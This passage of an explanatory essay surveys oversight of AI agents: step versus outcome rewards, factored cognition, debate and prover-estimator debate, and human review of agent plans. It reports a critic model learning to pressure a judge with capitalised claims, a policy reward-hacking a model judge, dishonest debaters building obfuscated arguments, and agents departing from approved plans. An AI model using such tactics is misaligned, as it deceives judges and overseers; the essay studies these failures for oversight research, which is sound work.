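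According to the partial reply in *MONA*, judging a plan is easier than making one, so the overseer doesn't have to be able to do the agent's work. In the discussion under the post, a co-author gives the example of booking a restaurant table. The overseer carelessly approves a click on "Menu" instead of "Book". On the next step, she can see what happened and approve going back, so the agent is a little inefficient but still useful. The co-author would also let the overseer see the immediate consequence of each action before scoring it.

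That works well for mistakes that are visible and reversible. But in the migration, the immediate result of the export is a message that it finished without an error. By the time anyone notices that something is missing, the agent has deleted the original.

Byrnes assumes that future AI will learn somewhat like a human brain, and he warns that his conclusions may not apply to language models. He also thought the penalty might be zero or even negative for the systems of 2023.

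### Working out the value of steps from totals

Human labels for each step are expensive, so developers would like to work out each step's value from final results. This is like working out the price of each item in a shop from receipts that show only totals, which is possible if the baskets vary enough. In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove that a similar method works for reinforcement learning under certain conditions.

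The method looks for a function r̂ that assigns a reward to every step, such that the rewards in each recorded run add up as closely as possible to that run's known total. Let J(π) be the true average total of an agent π, and J_r̂(π) the average that the estimated step rewards predict. With probability at least 1 − δ,

$$|J_{\hat r}(\pi) - J(\pi)| \;\lesssim\; H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C_{\text{sa}}\,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}$$

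H is the number of steps in a run, n is the number of recorded runs, and |ℛ| is the number of candidate reward functions. The symbol ≲ means "at most, up to a constant factor". C_sa is the largest ratio, across all situations and actions, between how often π takes that action in that situation and how often the agent that produced the recordings did.

C_sa depends on single steps, not whole runs, so the estimate still holds if the new agent puts familiar steps together in an order that never appears in the recordings. Jia and colleagues conclude that learning from totals is no harder statistically than learning from step rewards, apart from factors that grow as a power of H. Because of those factors, going from 10 steps to 200 takes 8,000 times as many runs to keep the same bound, if everything else stays the same. This is a worst-case guarantee, so the number of runs actually needed may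 be much lower.

The theorem also assumes that the true reward is one of the candidates and that each step's reward depends only on the recorded situation and action. The migration can break the second assumption. If the record doesn't show which tables the account can see, the same recorded export is sometimes good and sometimes bad. No function of the record can give the right reward in both cases, however many runs there are.

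The totals have to be right too. If they come from reviewers who approve a report because it sounds confident, the estimated step rewards will spread the reviewers' mistakes over the steps. The theorem therefore gives developers a reason to collect fewer step labels, but it doesn't help a supervisor who is missing a fact.

Developers who can restart the agent from any step and see how things turn out can reward a step by its advantage, which is how much it raises the expected final result compared with the agent's average choice at that point. Jia and colleagues prove that the advantage works as an optimal step reward. MONA excludes such rewards because they are derived from outcomes.

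### Step rewards for agents that use tools

*ToolComp* (Nath, Raja and colleagues, 2025) tested step rewards on tasks closer to an agent's work. Each of its 485 questions requires using several tools in sequence, from a set of 11 that includes web search, weather records, share prices and a Python interpreter. A model proposed each step, and people marked it as correct or rewrote it before the model went on. This produced 1,731 sets of step labels and a verified answer to every question.

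The researchers also trained process and outcome reward models on artificial data labelled by a language model, then used them to choose among an agent's attempts at the questions. The process models' first choices were right more often than the outcome models', by 19% for attempts from a basic model and 11% for attempts from a model with additional training. This suggests that the advantage Lightman and colleagues found in mathematics carries over to tool use, at least for models of that period.

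The benchmark is weaker evidence about hidden assumptions. The annotators marked a step as correct if it was a reasonable action towards the final answer, and searching a website that happens to be out of date is reasonable. Nath and colleagues also redid every question that was ambiguous or had a wrong answer, which is sensible for a benchmark but removes many of the cases in which an agent has to guess what the user meant. The questions also ask for information, so a wrong step doesn't delete anything.

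More recent work combines the two kinds of supervision. *Reconciling Process Supervision with Outcome-Based Credit in Agentic Policy Optimization* (Yang, Gan et al., 2026) starts from GRPO, a common outcome-based method in which an agent attempts the same task several times. If two of eight attempts succeed, every action in those two gets a credit of about +1.73, and every action in the other six gets about −0.58. An action that contributed nothing to a success therefore gets as much credit as the decisive one.

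The TASPO method redistributes credit within each attempt. A model reads the successful attempts at a task and extracts advice, such as which action must come before another. It keeps the advice that fits the attempt under review. TASPO then measures how much more likely the agent would have been to choose each action if it had seen this advice. Actions that the advice supports get more credit in a successful attempt and less blame in a failed one. The average credit of an attempt stays the same, and no action's credit changes sign.

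Yang and colleagues tested TASPO with three small models on household tasks in a text simulation, questions that require searching, and a simulated online shop. Averaged over the nine combinations, TASPO did 10.6% better than GRPO. With a three-billion-parameter model, success on the household tasks rose from 74.2% to 86.3%. When the same model was trained only to imitate the choices it made after seeing extra guidance, with no reward for the outcome, it reached 28.1%. This result shows that detailed feedback on steps can be a poor substitute for knowing whether the task succeeded, although the guidance isn't the same as careful human labels.

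In the migration, TASPO would depend on how the developers define success. If passing the 112 tests is enough, attempts that used the ordinary account count as successes, and the advice drawn from them may recommend that account. If the developers instead compare each copy with an administrator's list of tables, only complete exports succeed. Advice from a single attempt that used an administrator's account could then shift credit in all the others.

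## Whether a plan can be checked piece by piece

Someone who evaluates an agent's steps one at a time assumes that a bad plan will contain at least one step that looks bad by itself. Research on factored cognition tests this assumption by dividing a large judgement into small ones and giving each to a person who sees little of the rest. For the database migration, one reviewer could check the export, another the loading and another the deletion, without any of them needing to understand the whole plan.

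Small judgements are cheap, and people can make them about work they couldn't assess as a whole. But the method catches a bad plan only if every error shows up in at least one piece. If vᵢ is what reviewer i sees and fᵢ is the rule she judges by, it needs

$$\text{the plan fails} \;\Rightarrow\; f_i(v_i) = \text{reject for at least one } i$$

Checking a plan piece by piece is useful only if the reviewers also pass sound plans. They can all miss an error if it lies in how the pieces fit together, or if every reviewer takes the same false premise for granted. An assumption that can be separated from the rest of the plan can be checked as its own piece, but only if someone thinks to separate it.

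### A hundred steps, or one premise

Suppose a plan has 100 steps, each with an independent 99% chance of being right, and a mistake in any of them ruins it. The chance that all 100 are right is

$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$$

The plan will probably fail, even though a reviewer who looks at any single step has good reason to think that step is sound. Spot checks don't help much. If she checks ten steps without error and finds nothing wrong, the chance that the whole plan is sound rises only from 37% to 40%. After 50 such checks, it is still only 61%.

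These errors are at least contained in individual steps, so a team that checked every step perfectly would find them all. But real reviewers make mistakes, including rejecting sound steps. If they wrongly reject 2% of sound steps, and one rejection is enough to stop a plan, they will stop 87% of flawless 100-step plans.

Suppose a plan has only ten steps, all of which work on the exported copy of the database. Each step is correct if the export is complete and useless otherwise. A reviewer who assumes the export is complete will approve all ten steps even if it isn't, and so will ten separate reviewers who make the same assumption. If 5% of exports are incomplete, then 5% of the plans with ten approvals use an incomplete export, the same share as before the review.

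The approvals can still do harm, because they look like ten pieces of evidence. If a manager treated each one as an independent test that would have caught half of all bad exports, she would put the chance of an incomplete export at about one in 20,000 instead of one in 20. More reviewers would only make her more confident. She needs an eleventh piece, the question of whether the export contains every table, and a reviewer who can answer it.

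### Judging film reviews one step at a time

Ought (2020) tried divided judgement on arguments about Roger Ebert film reviews. An expert read a whole review and wrote a claim about it that was at least 90% likely to be true or at least 90% likely to be false. The expert backed the claim with subclaims, and each subclaim with quotations. A second expert added quotations meant to undermine each step.

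Judges who hadn't read the review then each saw one step of the argument. Some read a subclaim with its quotations and estimated how likely it was to be true. Others were told to assume that all the subclaims were true and estimated how likely the main claim was. This assumption was reasonable because other judges were checking the subclaims. At least four people judged each step, and a claim was accepted only if every step passed.

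Without any arguments, people performed at chance. They did better with the arguments, but the size of the improvement depended on the pass mark, which Ought chose after seeing the results. Under a very strict rule, roughly that even the most sceptical judge had to give a step more than 23%, the method accepted 10 of 24 true claims and 1 of 25 false ones. Under a more ordinary rule, which required the 25th-percentile judgement to exceed 50%, it accepted 12 true claims and 9 false ones. Youden's J, where 0 is no better than a blind rule and 1 is perfect, was about 0.38 under the strict rule and 0.14 under the more ordinary one.

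The rule mattered so much because judges disagreed widely about the same step. They also tended to believe the claims, and on most steps their average estimate was above 50% even when the claim was false.

In eight of the nine false claims that got through under the ordinary rule, the judges did not notice that a key piece of evidence was missing. One claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims were that the reviewer emphasised the film's politics, described its politically charged reception, and was excited that it was spreading despite the ban. None of these connects the excitement to the politics, though together they seem to support the claim. The reviewer was glad because of the film's artistic treatment of history.

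The opposing expert couldn't point this out, because she could reply only with quotations and no sentence in the review mentions what the argument lacks. A similar problem arose with a claim that a film was about high-school activists. The supporting quotations called the characters "kids" and "brats". Remarks scattered through the review showed that they were older (one was a college graduate), but no short quotation could include all of those remarks.

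An agent's unstated assumption is hard to catch for the same reason. A reviewer who checks the steps for faults has nothing to mark, because the assumption isn't a faulty step. Ought had suggested, but not yet tried, letting the opposing expert object in her own words, which would allow her to say that something is missing.

Checking piece by piece also led the method to reject some true claims. Of the 12 it rejected under the ordinary rule, six had ambiguous or indirect evidence. A review can spend two paragraphs showing that a film is unconventional without ever calling it that, and a few short quotations may not convey this. The exact rates don't mean much, because there were only 49 arguments and the pass mark was fitted afterwards. The experiment also couldn't show whether arguments with a layer of subclaims did better than arguments with quotations alone.

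### Finding the faulty piece when the answer is known

Three years later, researchers at the same organisation used division for a different purpose. In *Iterated Decomposition*, Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues (2023) built programs that answer questions about scientific papers through a series of language model calls. A developer starts with a simple division of the task and tests it on papers for which the right answers are known. When an answer is wrong, she looks through a record of every call to find the one that failed, improves it or splits it further, and runs the program again.

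One task was to describe the placebo used in a medical trial. The first version of the program found the most relevant section of the paper and extracted a description from it. If the description was wrong, the developer could see whether the program had picked the wrong section or misread the right one. Accuracy on papers held back for testing rose from 25% to 65% on this task, from 53% to 70% on judging how well participants had kept to a treatment, and from 38% to 69% on questions about language-processing papers.

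These large gains show that dividing a task makes a known failure much easier to trace. But the developers always had the correct answer, so they knew which runs had failed before they started looking, whereas the company in the migration example had no sign that anything had failed.

Reppert and colleagues also cite a finding by Press and others about questions that depend on several simpler ones. When language models from 2022 answered all the simpler questions correctly, they still got the full question wrong about 40% of the time. Today's models may do much better, but a reviewer who checked only the simpler answers would have correctly approved each one and missed the error in combining them.

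### Debate before a human judge

Checking every piece of a long plan takes a lot of work. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a method that takes less work, in which two AI systems argue about an answer and a human judge decides who has won. The debaters break the question into smaller ones, then keep splitting whichever part they disagree about until they reach something the judge can check. If each claim splits into ten and this happens three times, the judge checks only one of the 1,000 resulting claims.

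Beth Barnes, who worked on debate at OpenAI, used a holiday plan to explain the method to Filan, the host of the podcast AXRP. One AI suggests a destination, and the other points out that the traveller's passport won't be ready in time. The first replies that an express passport service would still cost less than flying to the rival destination. The plan depended on the unstated assumption that the traveller would have a valid passport, and the second AI exposed this assumption because doing so helped it win.

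*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from programming. One AI writes a large change to a program, and another reviews it and claims that a certain function returns the wrong value. The first AI traces the function step by step, the reviewer disputes what one library call does, and the first AI cites the library's documentation. The reviewer then says that the documentation is for a different version from the one running in production. A person can check the version in a minute without understanding the rest of the code.

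Debate can make a hidden assumption visible and separate it from the rest of the plan. It is mainly a training method. A single transcript is good evidence only if the losing side argued well, but the hope is that over many debates, both AIs learn that false claims lose.

This works only if one of the debaters knows about the problem. Barnes told Filan that debate is meant to draw out what a model knows and won't help with failures that come from ignorance. If neither AI knows that ordinary accounts can't see two of the tables, they will probably end a debate about the migration agreeing that the export is complete. An opponent might still ask how anyone knows the list is complete, which could prompt a check.

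### Errors that nobody can locate

Debate can also fail when both sides know that an argument is wrong. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater builds a long argument for a false conclusion, with a few bad steps somewhere in it. Both debaters know the conclusion is false, but neither knows which steps are bad.

Their simplest illustration is RSA-2048, an enormous number that nobody has factored. The honest debater can run a quick mathematical test that shows it isn't prime. The dishonest debater says it is prime. Any number that isn't prime has a factor no larger than its square root, so she picks a number X in that range and makes two claims: there is no factor below X, and there is none from X up to the square root. One of the claims must be false, but to say which, the honest debater would have to start factoring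 the number, which she can't do.

The honest debater has to pick one of the two ranges anyway, and the dishonest debater splits that range in half and makes a new claim about each half. After ten rounds there are 1,024 possible ranges. If only one contains a factor, a debater who guesses at every split will reach it about once in 1,000 debates. In the other 999, the judge checks a claim that turns out to be true and the dishonest side wins.

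The honest debater can tell the judge that her opponent's argument must contain an error somewhere, but her opponent can say the same about hers. The judge then has two long arguments, each with a critic who insists it contains an error but can't find one. Any step he checks in the honest argument will be right, and any step he checks in the dishonest one will almost certainly be right too. To tell them apart, he would have to check a large share of the steps, which is the work that debate was supposed to save him.

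In this particular example, Barnes and Christiano think the honest side could probably win by explaining that errors in her kind of proof are easy to find and errors in her opponent's aren't. Their worry is that such arguments can be built for almost anything. Take a false claim F and some unrelated statement A that has an even chance of being true. The debater asserts

$$(1)\; A \qquad\qquad (2)\; A \Rightarrow F$$

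Together these two claims prove F. If A is true, the second is false, and if A is false, the first is false. So exactly one is false, and anyone who doesn't know whether A is true can't tell which. The debater can split each claim again in the same way, as many times as they like.

### What the physics debates showed

Barnes and Christiano found the problem by having people who knew physics play the debaters and argue about physics questions. The judges, recruited online, had to pass a short test of critical reasoning. They also had to get at least one easy physics problem wrong, so that they couldn't work out the answers themselves.

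At first, the dishonest side won with ordinary tricks, so the researchers changed the rules to block them. Under the new rules, debaters who dodged questions had to state explicit claims that the other side could pick from. Some debaters also made a vague statement early on and later gave it whichever meaning suited them. With AI debaters, researchers can save a copy of the debater when it makes the statement and later ask the copy what the statement meant. These debaters were people, so a teammate who had seen only the debate up to that point answered instead.

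No change to the debate rules fixed obfuscation. As far as the researchers could tell, a dishonest debater could build an obfuscated argument for every physics question they were studying, and it would look the same as an honest one. Honest arguments were also long. Two had around 30 claims each with less than half of the argument written out, and a single wrong claim could undermine the whole argument. A judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a small claim at the bottom of the argument to favour the honest side on it. Barnes and Christiano thought that was probably too much to ask, and even 99% per step wasn't enough in the 100-step plan.

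The experts often had good reasons for their answers that they couldn't put into the debate. Someone who has solved hundreds of physics problems may feel that an approach won't work, but a lay judge can't check that feeling. An administrator who says that migrations like this one usually go wrong somewhere is in much the same position. She may be right, but the agent can still ask her which step she objects to.

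This evidence is a set of arguments that the researchers built and examined themselves, and they do not report how often the arguments fooled judges. When a reader asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws, Barnes replied that nobody had tested this systematically. The finding is best read as showing that the tactic exists and is hard to rule out.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that a debate can be trusted either when the argument is small enough that a search would find even a single flaw, or when it is robust enough that only many flaws together would make it wrong.

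### Letting the critic be unsure

Prover-estimator debate, the protocol that Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose, builds on that idea of robustness. It no longer asks the critic to find the error. One AI, the prover (Alice), gives an answer and breaks it into subclaims. The other, the estimator (Bob), only says how likely he thinks each one is to be true. A debate goes like this:

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob gives the probability that the answer is yes.
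2. Alice divides the current claim into subclaims and says whether Bob's estimate for that claim was too high, too low or about right.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on one another.
4. Alice picks the subclaim where she thinks Bob is most wrong, and steps 2 and 3 repeat for that one.
5. At the bottom, a human judgement settles the last claim.

Alice earns points when Bob's estimates don't fit together and she has predicted in which direction. Rounds are numbered downwards, so that the last one is round 0. In round k she receives

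$$r_k = \frac{a_k\,(m_k - \hat p_k)}{\rho^{k}}$$

and Bob loses the same amount. Here p̂ₖ is Bob's earlier estimate for the current claim, and aₖ is −1 if Alice called it too high, 1 if she called it too low and 0 otherwise. mₖ is 1 or 0, depending on whether the claim comes out true when answers to its subclaims are drawn at random from Bob's new estimates. In the last round, mₖ is the human verdict instead. The number ρ, explained below, makes later rounds count for more. Alice also gets a small reward at the start if her answer agrees with a random draw from Bob's first estimate.

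Suppose Alice claims that a number is prime and offers ten subclaims, each saying that a certain range contains no factor. Bob knows the number isn't prime. He says that exactly one subclaim is false but that he doesn't know which, so he gives each a 90% chance of being true. If Alice picks one and calls 90% too low, she gains 0.1 if the range contains no factor and loses 0.9 if it does. Her average gain is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0. She could gain on average only if she knew more than Bob about where the factor is, which she doesn't. In ordinary debate, Bob would have had to guess which subclaim was false, and would usually have lost.

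There is a price for this. Bob can now sink an honest argument too, by being slightly doubtful about a large number of its subclaims. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require honest arguments to be stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong,

$$P(\text{conclusion wrong}) \le \rho\,\varepsilon$$

This has to hold however the errors are related, even if they always or never occur together. In the paper's example, the claim is that a majority of studies on a drug find that it works, and two-thirds of them do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the claim, so ρ is 4. The table compares this example with two other cases.

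| What the conclusion needs | ρ | Chance that it is wrong if each claim has a 1% chance of being wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 steps of a plan are right | 100 | up to 100% |
| Most studies support a drug, and two-thirds appear to | 4 | up to 4% |
| At least one of three backups is complete | 1 | up to 1% |

The 100-step plan's chance of containing at least one error reaches 100% only if no two errors ever occur in the same run. If errors are independent, the chance is 63%, as in the earlier example.

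### What the theorem guarantees

The main theorem has two parts. In the first, Alice knows the answers to all her subclaims and has a stable way of dividing the question. She can then earn at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average, whatever Bob does, where d sets the number of rounds. In the second, Alice may do anything she likes, including building obfuscated arguments. There is then always some Bob who can hold her average to

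$$\frac{P(\text{Alice's answer is correct})}{\rho^{\,d+1}} + \eta$$

where η can be made as small as one likes by giving Bob more computation. A dishonest Alice therefore can't do much better than her rate of correct answers allows, so training should push her towards answering correctly.

Stability appears only in the first part. The protocol rejects unstable honest arguments along with the dishonest ones they resemble, so it loses some true answers but doesn't accept false ones as a result. The current version of the paper, from July 2026, corrects an error in the main theorem that came from an earlier definition of stability.

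The guarantee is weaker in practice than it sounds. The limit on Bob's computation includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims in each division. This factor is 512 for three subclaims and about a billion for ten. The proof also shows only that a suitable Bob exists. The procedure that constructs him needs the true answers, so developers would have to hope that ordinary training finds him.

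Training may also need on the order of ρ^d debates before it gets a useful signal. A question that splits into three subclaims at each of five levels (d = 5) has 243 small claims at the bottom. If all three subclaims must hold at each split, ρ is 3 and the number of debates is also around 243, so debate is no more efficient than checking every claim. If all three are true but any two would be enough, ρ is 1.5 and the number is about eight.

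### Plans that survive a mistake

An agent's plan meets the stability condition if no single wrong belief, or small group of them, can ruin it. The migration plan doesn't meet it, because one incomplete export can ruin the plan. Keeping the old server for a while and having an administrator make a separate backup would make the plan much more stable, because an error in any one copy would then do little harm. Plans to send an email or pay a supplier are harder to improve in this way, because one wrong action can cause the damage.

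Brown-Cohen and colleagues similarly argue that Alice should supply enough tests to show together that a program probably works, even if Bob slightly doubts each one. This is good advice for any agent that has to convince a reviewer, with or without a debate.

Stability doesn't solve the shared-premise problem. Suppose the agent makes three backups from the same restricted account. One complete copy would be enough, so the argument is as stable as it could be. But all three lack the same two tables, so the chance of losing data is still 5%. If Bob and the human judge both believe that the account can see everything, Bob will rate the claim as nearly certain, the judge will agree, and nobody will gain anything by objecting. The theorem assumes that human judgement is correct, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave systematic human errors to future work.

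Barnes was impressed by the mathematics but didn't think it should change many minds about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She had always seen the difficulty as telling honest arguments from obfuscated ones. A protocol that rejects everything that might be obfuscated is safe, but it doesn't tell the two apart. She thought it possible that obfuscated arguments are rare in practice, or that the honest debaters in her own experiments had used the wrong tactics and could have built more robust cases from independent lines of evidence. She also hoped for a protocol that could detect when the debaters understand an argument well enough to find a flaw if there were one.

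### Training debaters in 2026

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, describe their work as the first full test of prover-estimator debate with trained language models. The models debated the correct answers to reading comprehension questions, and larger models stood in for the human judge. Almost nothing improved, as the estimator's accuracy stayed around 60% and the prover barely changed its behaviour. In a published example, the prover's subclaims had little to do with the claim they were meant to support, and the estimator gave nearly everything a probability close to 50% even though it had the passage in front of it.

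Guan and Hou argue that the problem is structural, because the rewards that make honesty the best strategy in theory don't give the models enough to learn from in training. They may be right, but the experiment can't rule out simpler explanations. The models had between one and eight billion parameters, the debates were short, and the training didn't reward the prover for coherent subclaims. The study also didn't measure obfuscation. Guan and Hou say that the results don't refute the protocol. The failure also came too early to test the part of the protocol that matters here.

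Simpler forms of debate have done better. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports that debate on code, logic and maths problems improved on consultancy, in which a single AI argues its case to the judge. The judge was a weaker model than the debaters, and debate improved on consultancy only when the judge was above a certain level of ability. A company that wants debate to make up for a reviewer's lack of knowledge therefore still needs a fairly capable reviewer.

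In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton of Google DeepMind report on training with a single exchange of this kind. Alice solves a competition maths problem, Bob criticises the solution, and a language model judges whether it is right. When the researchers trained Alice on the judge's verdicts without Bob, the verdicts kept getting more favourable, but her true accuracy peaked and then fell. With Bob, her accuracy reached a higher level and stayed there. Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the best accuracy from training on the judge alone and the best from training on the correct answers.

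Bob pointed out real mistakes, but he also learned to write in capital letters and insist that the judge must reject a catastrophically flawed solution. In early experiments without a limit on the length of his criticism, he fooled the judge so often that accuracy collapsed, so the researchers kept his criticism short. Brown-Cohen and Kenton worry that the limit may also prevent him from making some substantive objections. Objections to unstated assumptions could well be among these, since a critic has to explain that the plan depends on an assumption before he can say why the assumption might be false.

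## Inspecting a plan before it is carried out

Many users can read an agent's plan before it starts work, though few will ever stage a debate about that work. The agent lists the steps it intends to take, the user edits or approves them, and the agent carries them out. In the database migration, the company could remove the step "delete the original" before the agent acted on it.

Programmers often go further and write the plan together with the agent. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026), an interview study of 17 experienced developers, calls this co-planning. The developers question the agent's choices, such as using two classes in the code, and break large tasks into pieces small enough to test. When the agent keeps misunderstanding what the plan should do, one of them writes the central piece of code by hand and gives it to the agent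 as a guide.

A reviewer who approves a plan is relying on three things. The plan must be sound as written, meaning that it would reach the goal if everything it takes for granted were true. Its assumptions must in fact be true. And the agent must follow it. If a failure in any of these ruins the task, then

$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{sound}) \times P(\text{assumptions true} \mid \text{sound}) \times P(\text{followed} \mid \text{sound, assumptions true})$$

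Suppose these probabilities are 80%, 95% and 90%. The task then succeeds 68% of the time. A reviewer who finds and corrects every flaw in the written plan raises this to 85.5%. To raise it further, she needs facts about the world or about how the agent behaves, which she can't get by reading the plan. For example, the migration plan was sound as written and the agent followed it exactly, but the export was incomplete.

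### Plans that look right

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested how well people judge and improve plans. The 248 participants, recruited online, used an agent built on GPT-3.5-turbo for six everyday tasks in a simulation. The model's plan was sound for three tasks and flawed for the other three. Half of the participants could add, delete, edit or split steps before the agent began, while the others had to accept the plan as it was. Within each half, some participants approved or corrected every action as the agent worked and the others let it run, which made four groups of about 60 people.

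One task was to make two currency exchanges, buying 10,000 euros and selling 5,000 dollars. The model's plan put both into a single step. The step read well, but the software turned each step into one action, so the agent always left out an exchange. The participants could have spotted the problem, because a tutorial had explained this rule. Yet 80–89% of those who couldn't edit the plan said they trusted it to give the right result, and it failed every time. Approving the actions one by one didn't help them, because they couldn't add the missing step once the agent had started.

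The table shows all six tasks. Each range covers the group that approved individual actions and the group that didn't.

| Task | Model's plan | Trusted the plan (no editing) | Right result (no editing) | Right result (editing allowed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency exchange | Flawed | 80–89% | 0% | 10–13% |
| Credit card payment | Flawed | 79–89% | 72–78% | 66–75% |
| Television repair | Flawed | 90–97% | 42–44% | 36–52% |
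| Alarm | Sound | 94–97% | 89–95% | 75–82% |
| Flights | Sound | 84–87% | 91–98% | 90–92% |
| Trip to Japan | Sound | 81% | 6–23% | 3–22% |

Among people who couldn't edit, average trust was 87% for both the sound and the flawed plans. If trusting a plan counts as accepting it, their Youden's J was 0, the same as for a reviewer who accepts reports at random. This slightly understates how well they judged the plans, because the credit card plan, unlike the currency plan, usually worked despite its flaw.

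Editing plans did not make people more critical or better at judging them, although He and colleagues had expected it to. It slightly lowered the average quality of the plans, mainly because people damaged plans that had been fine. Quality fell most in the alarm task. Editing clearly improved only the currency plan, and even there most participants missed the problem. Across all six tasks, editing did not significantly change the share of correct results, but it left people more frustrated, with a heavier mental load and less confidence in the plan.

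He and colleagues suspect that the plans misled people by looking plausible. The plans were neatly numbered and covered most of what the task required, and one participant could find no "space for improvement" in them. A newer model than GPT-3.5-turbo would write fewer flawed plans, but its mistakes may look just as plausible.

These participants also had an advantage that many users lack, because the task description contained everything they needed to judge the plan. They did not have to find out whether a bank account existed or what the person making the request had left unsaid.

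### Making reviewers think about assumptions

A designer could make people stop and think before they accept a plan because it looks right. Psychologists call an interface step that does this a cognitive forcing function. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), whose plan for analysing customer reviews was an earlier example, tested two such functions on 214 people. Each participant reviewed an AI-written plan and the finished draft based on it for each of five writing tasks, such as summarising a news article or tidying up council meeting minutes.

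The researchers planted one error in each of three plans: a step that was wrong for the task, a missing step, and a set of irrelevant steps. Each error carried over into the draft. After looking at the plan and the draft, participants rated how ready the work was. They then did their group's assigned exercise, rated the work again and wrote feedback on it.

In the assumptions group, participants picked a step and decided what the AI must have assumed in choosing it. In the what-if group, they picked the step they thought most critical and considered what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both exercises, and a control group just clicked "Proceed".

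Ghosh and colleagues counted a participant as overreliant on a task if they accepted work that contained a planted error. Overreliance was lowest in the assumptions group and highest in the what-if group, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.008). The effect size, Cramér's V, was 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1, which for groups of this size means a gap of roughly 19 percentage points at most. Neither group differed significantly from the control group. The experiment gives some reason to prefer questions about assumptions to what-if questions, but it doesn't establish that either is better than a "Proceed" button.

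A second analysis makes the result harder to interpret. It used a statistical model to adjust for differences between participants and tasks, and put accuracy at 33% in the assumptions group, 52% in the control group and 58% in the what-if group. This exactly reverses the unadjusted ranking of the four groups, in which the assumptions group was the most accurate. The tasks with planted errors also go from harder to easier. This could have happened if the researchers had accidentally swapped right and wrong answers in the model, in which case the adjusted figures would favour the assumptions exercise, even over the control. But the paper describes the two analyses as consistent, so this is only a guess.

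The assumptions group didn't report a heavier workload than the others. Participants who did both exercises found them the most helpful, but the combination didn't significantly reduce overreliance.

GPT-4o wrote both the plans and the assumptions that participants chose from, along with a decoy for each step. Participants could type in their own assumptions, but a list steers people towards the ones it contains. For the step "export the data", a model might list the assumption that the new server can read the exported file. If the list omits the account's permissions, the reviewer may not consider them. The experiment also measured whether people found errors in the plan as written, so it can't show how often they would discover that an assumption was false.

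In separate interviews with 12 people, though, the exercise did expose some relevant assumptions. One participant had skimmed the draft and didn't know how to start checking it. When asked about assumptions, they went back to a step and noticed that it relied on information missing from the source material. Another saw that the plan put one group's interests first, which the task hadn't asked for.

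### Developers who read the plan instead of the code

Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed professional developers, who know their own projects and so might be expected to inspect plans more closely than online participants do. These developers put a lot of work into plans, but several then treated the plan as a faithful account of what the agent had done and judged the code by how good the plan looked. One developer reads the plan, objects to anything that seems wrong and ignores the rest: "I don't care what it does in between."

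Agents write more code than people can comfortably read, and developers find code they didn't write hard to follow, which gives them a practical reason to inspect the plan first. One developer said that criticising every step was too slow, and now settles a series of documents with the agent, from the product's requirements down to a list of tasks, which the agent is then meant to follow blindly. But another still approves every line, because colleagues make decisions that depend on knowing exactly what the code does.

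The interviews contain reasons to doubt that agents keep to their plans. The developer with the series of documents had learned "as a hard lesson" not to leave an agent alone, because it would make an important technical decision in one part of a project, forget it hours later and decide differently elsewhere. A second developer said that agents sometimes go off on a tangent, and a third said that after half an hour to an hour they start doing things nobody asked for.

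The interviews took place in July and August 2025, and 12 of the 17 developers worked for the same company as the researchers. They mostly gave agents small tasks, which give an agent less room to drift. Their accounts show that some experienced developers rely on the plan in this way, but not how common the habit is or how often it fails.

In a study of a much weaker agent, He and colleagues found that 235 of the 717 runs with plans of the highest quality (33%) still ended in a wrong result. In about half of these failures, the agent chose the right tool but gave it a wrong detail, such as an incorrect date or amount. In nearly all the others, it failed to produce a usable action. Someone reading the plan would not have seen any of these problems.

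Most of these failures seem to come from the trip to Japan, since the other two sound plans nearly always worked. The plan correctly told the agent to select an itinerary, but the agent often selected one that didn't fit the request. Approving each action raised the share of correct results on this task from about 5% to over 20%, but most participants still let the wrong itinerary through.

Today's agents would probably book that trip without difficulty. But neither study measured how often a current agent departs from an approved plan, so the developers' trust is based mainly on their own experience. That experience is incomplete, because a developer who reads only the plan will miss many of the departures.

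An agent that follows its plan exactly can also do harm. If the migration agent had stopped before the deletion because the export looked suspect, it would have departed from the approved plan but saved the company's data.

### Choices that come up on the way

Suppose the migration agent starts loading the customers and finds that 300 of them share an email address with another customer, which the new database doesn't allow. The agent can merge the records, keep the newer one of each pair, or invent a placeholder address. Each option involves an assumption, for example that two records with the same address belong to the same person, when they might belong to a husband and wife in a family business.

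The user couldn't have found this assumption in the plan, however carefully she read it. When the agent wrote "load the data onto the new server", it hadn't yet seen the duplicates, so it had no choice to make about them. Many assumptions arise this way, as the user studies of a web agent mentioned earlier also found.

A short rule is more practical than a plan that covers every situation the agent might meet. Ten possible discoveries, each of which may or may not happen, already give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, and that counts only the discoveries somebody thought of. Instead, the user could approve the plan on condition that the agent checks with her before it merges, deletes or overwrites any customer's record. She doesn't have to foresee the duplicates for this to work, but the agent has to recognise that the rule applies.

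The agent can also investigate before it writes the plan. One participant in the study by He and colleagues wanted to plan, test, observe the result and then return to planning. The researchers also suggest a trial run in simulation, after which the user would see both the plan and its result. Loading a copy of the customer data into a test database would have revealed the 300 duplicates before anyone approved the plan. It wouldn't have revealed the two missing tables, because an agent using the same account would have run the trial with the same 38 tables.

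### When agents ask

The most direct way to resolve a doubtful assumption is for the agent to ask the user about it. The user can then answer "keep the old server for now" without judging the rest of the plan. The agent can ask at any time, including about choices that come up halfway through.

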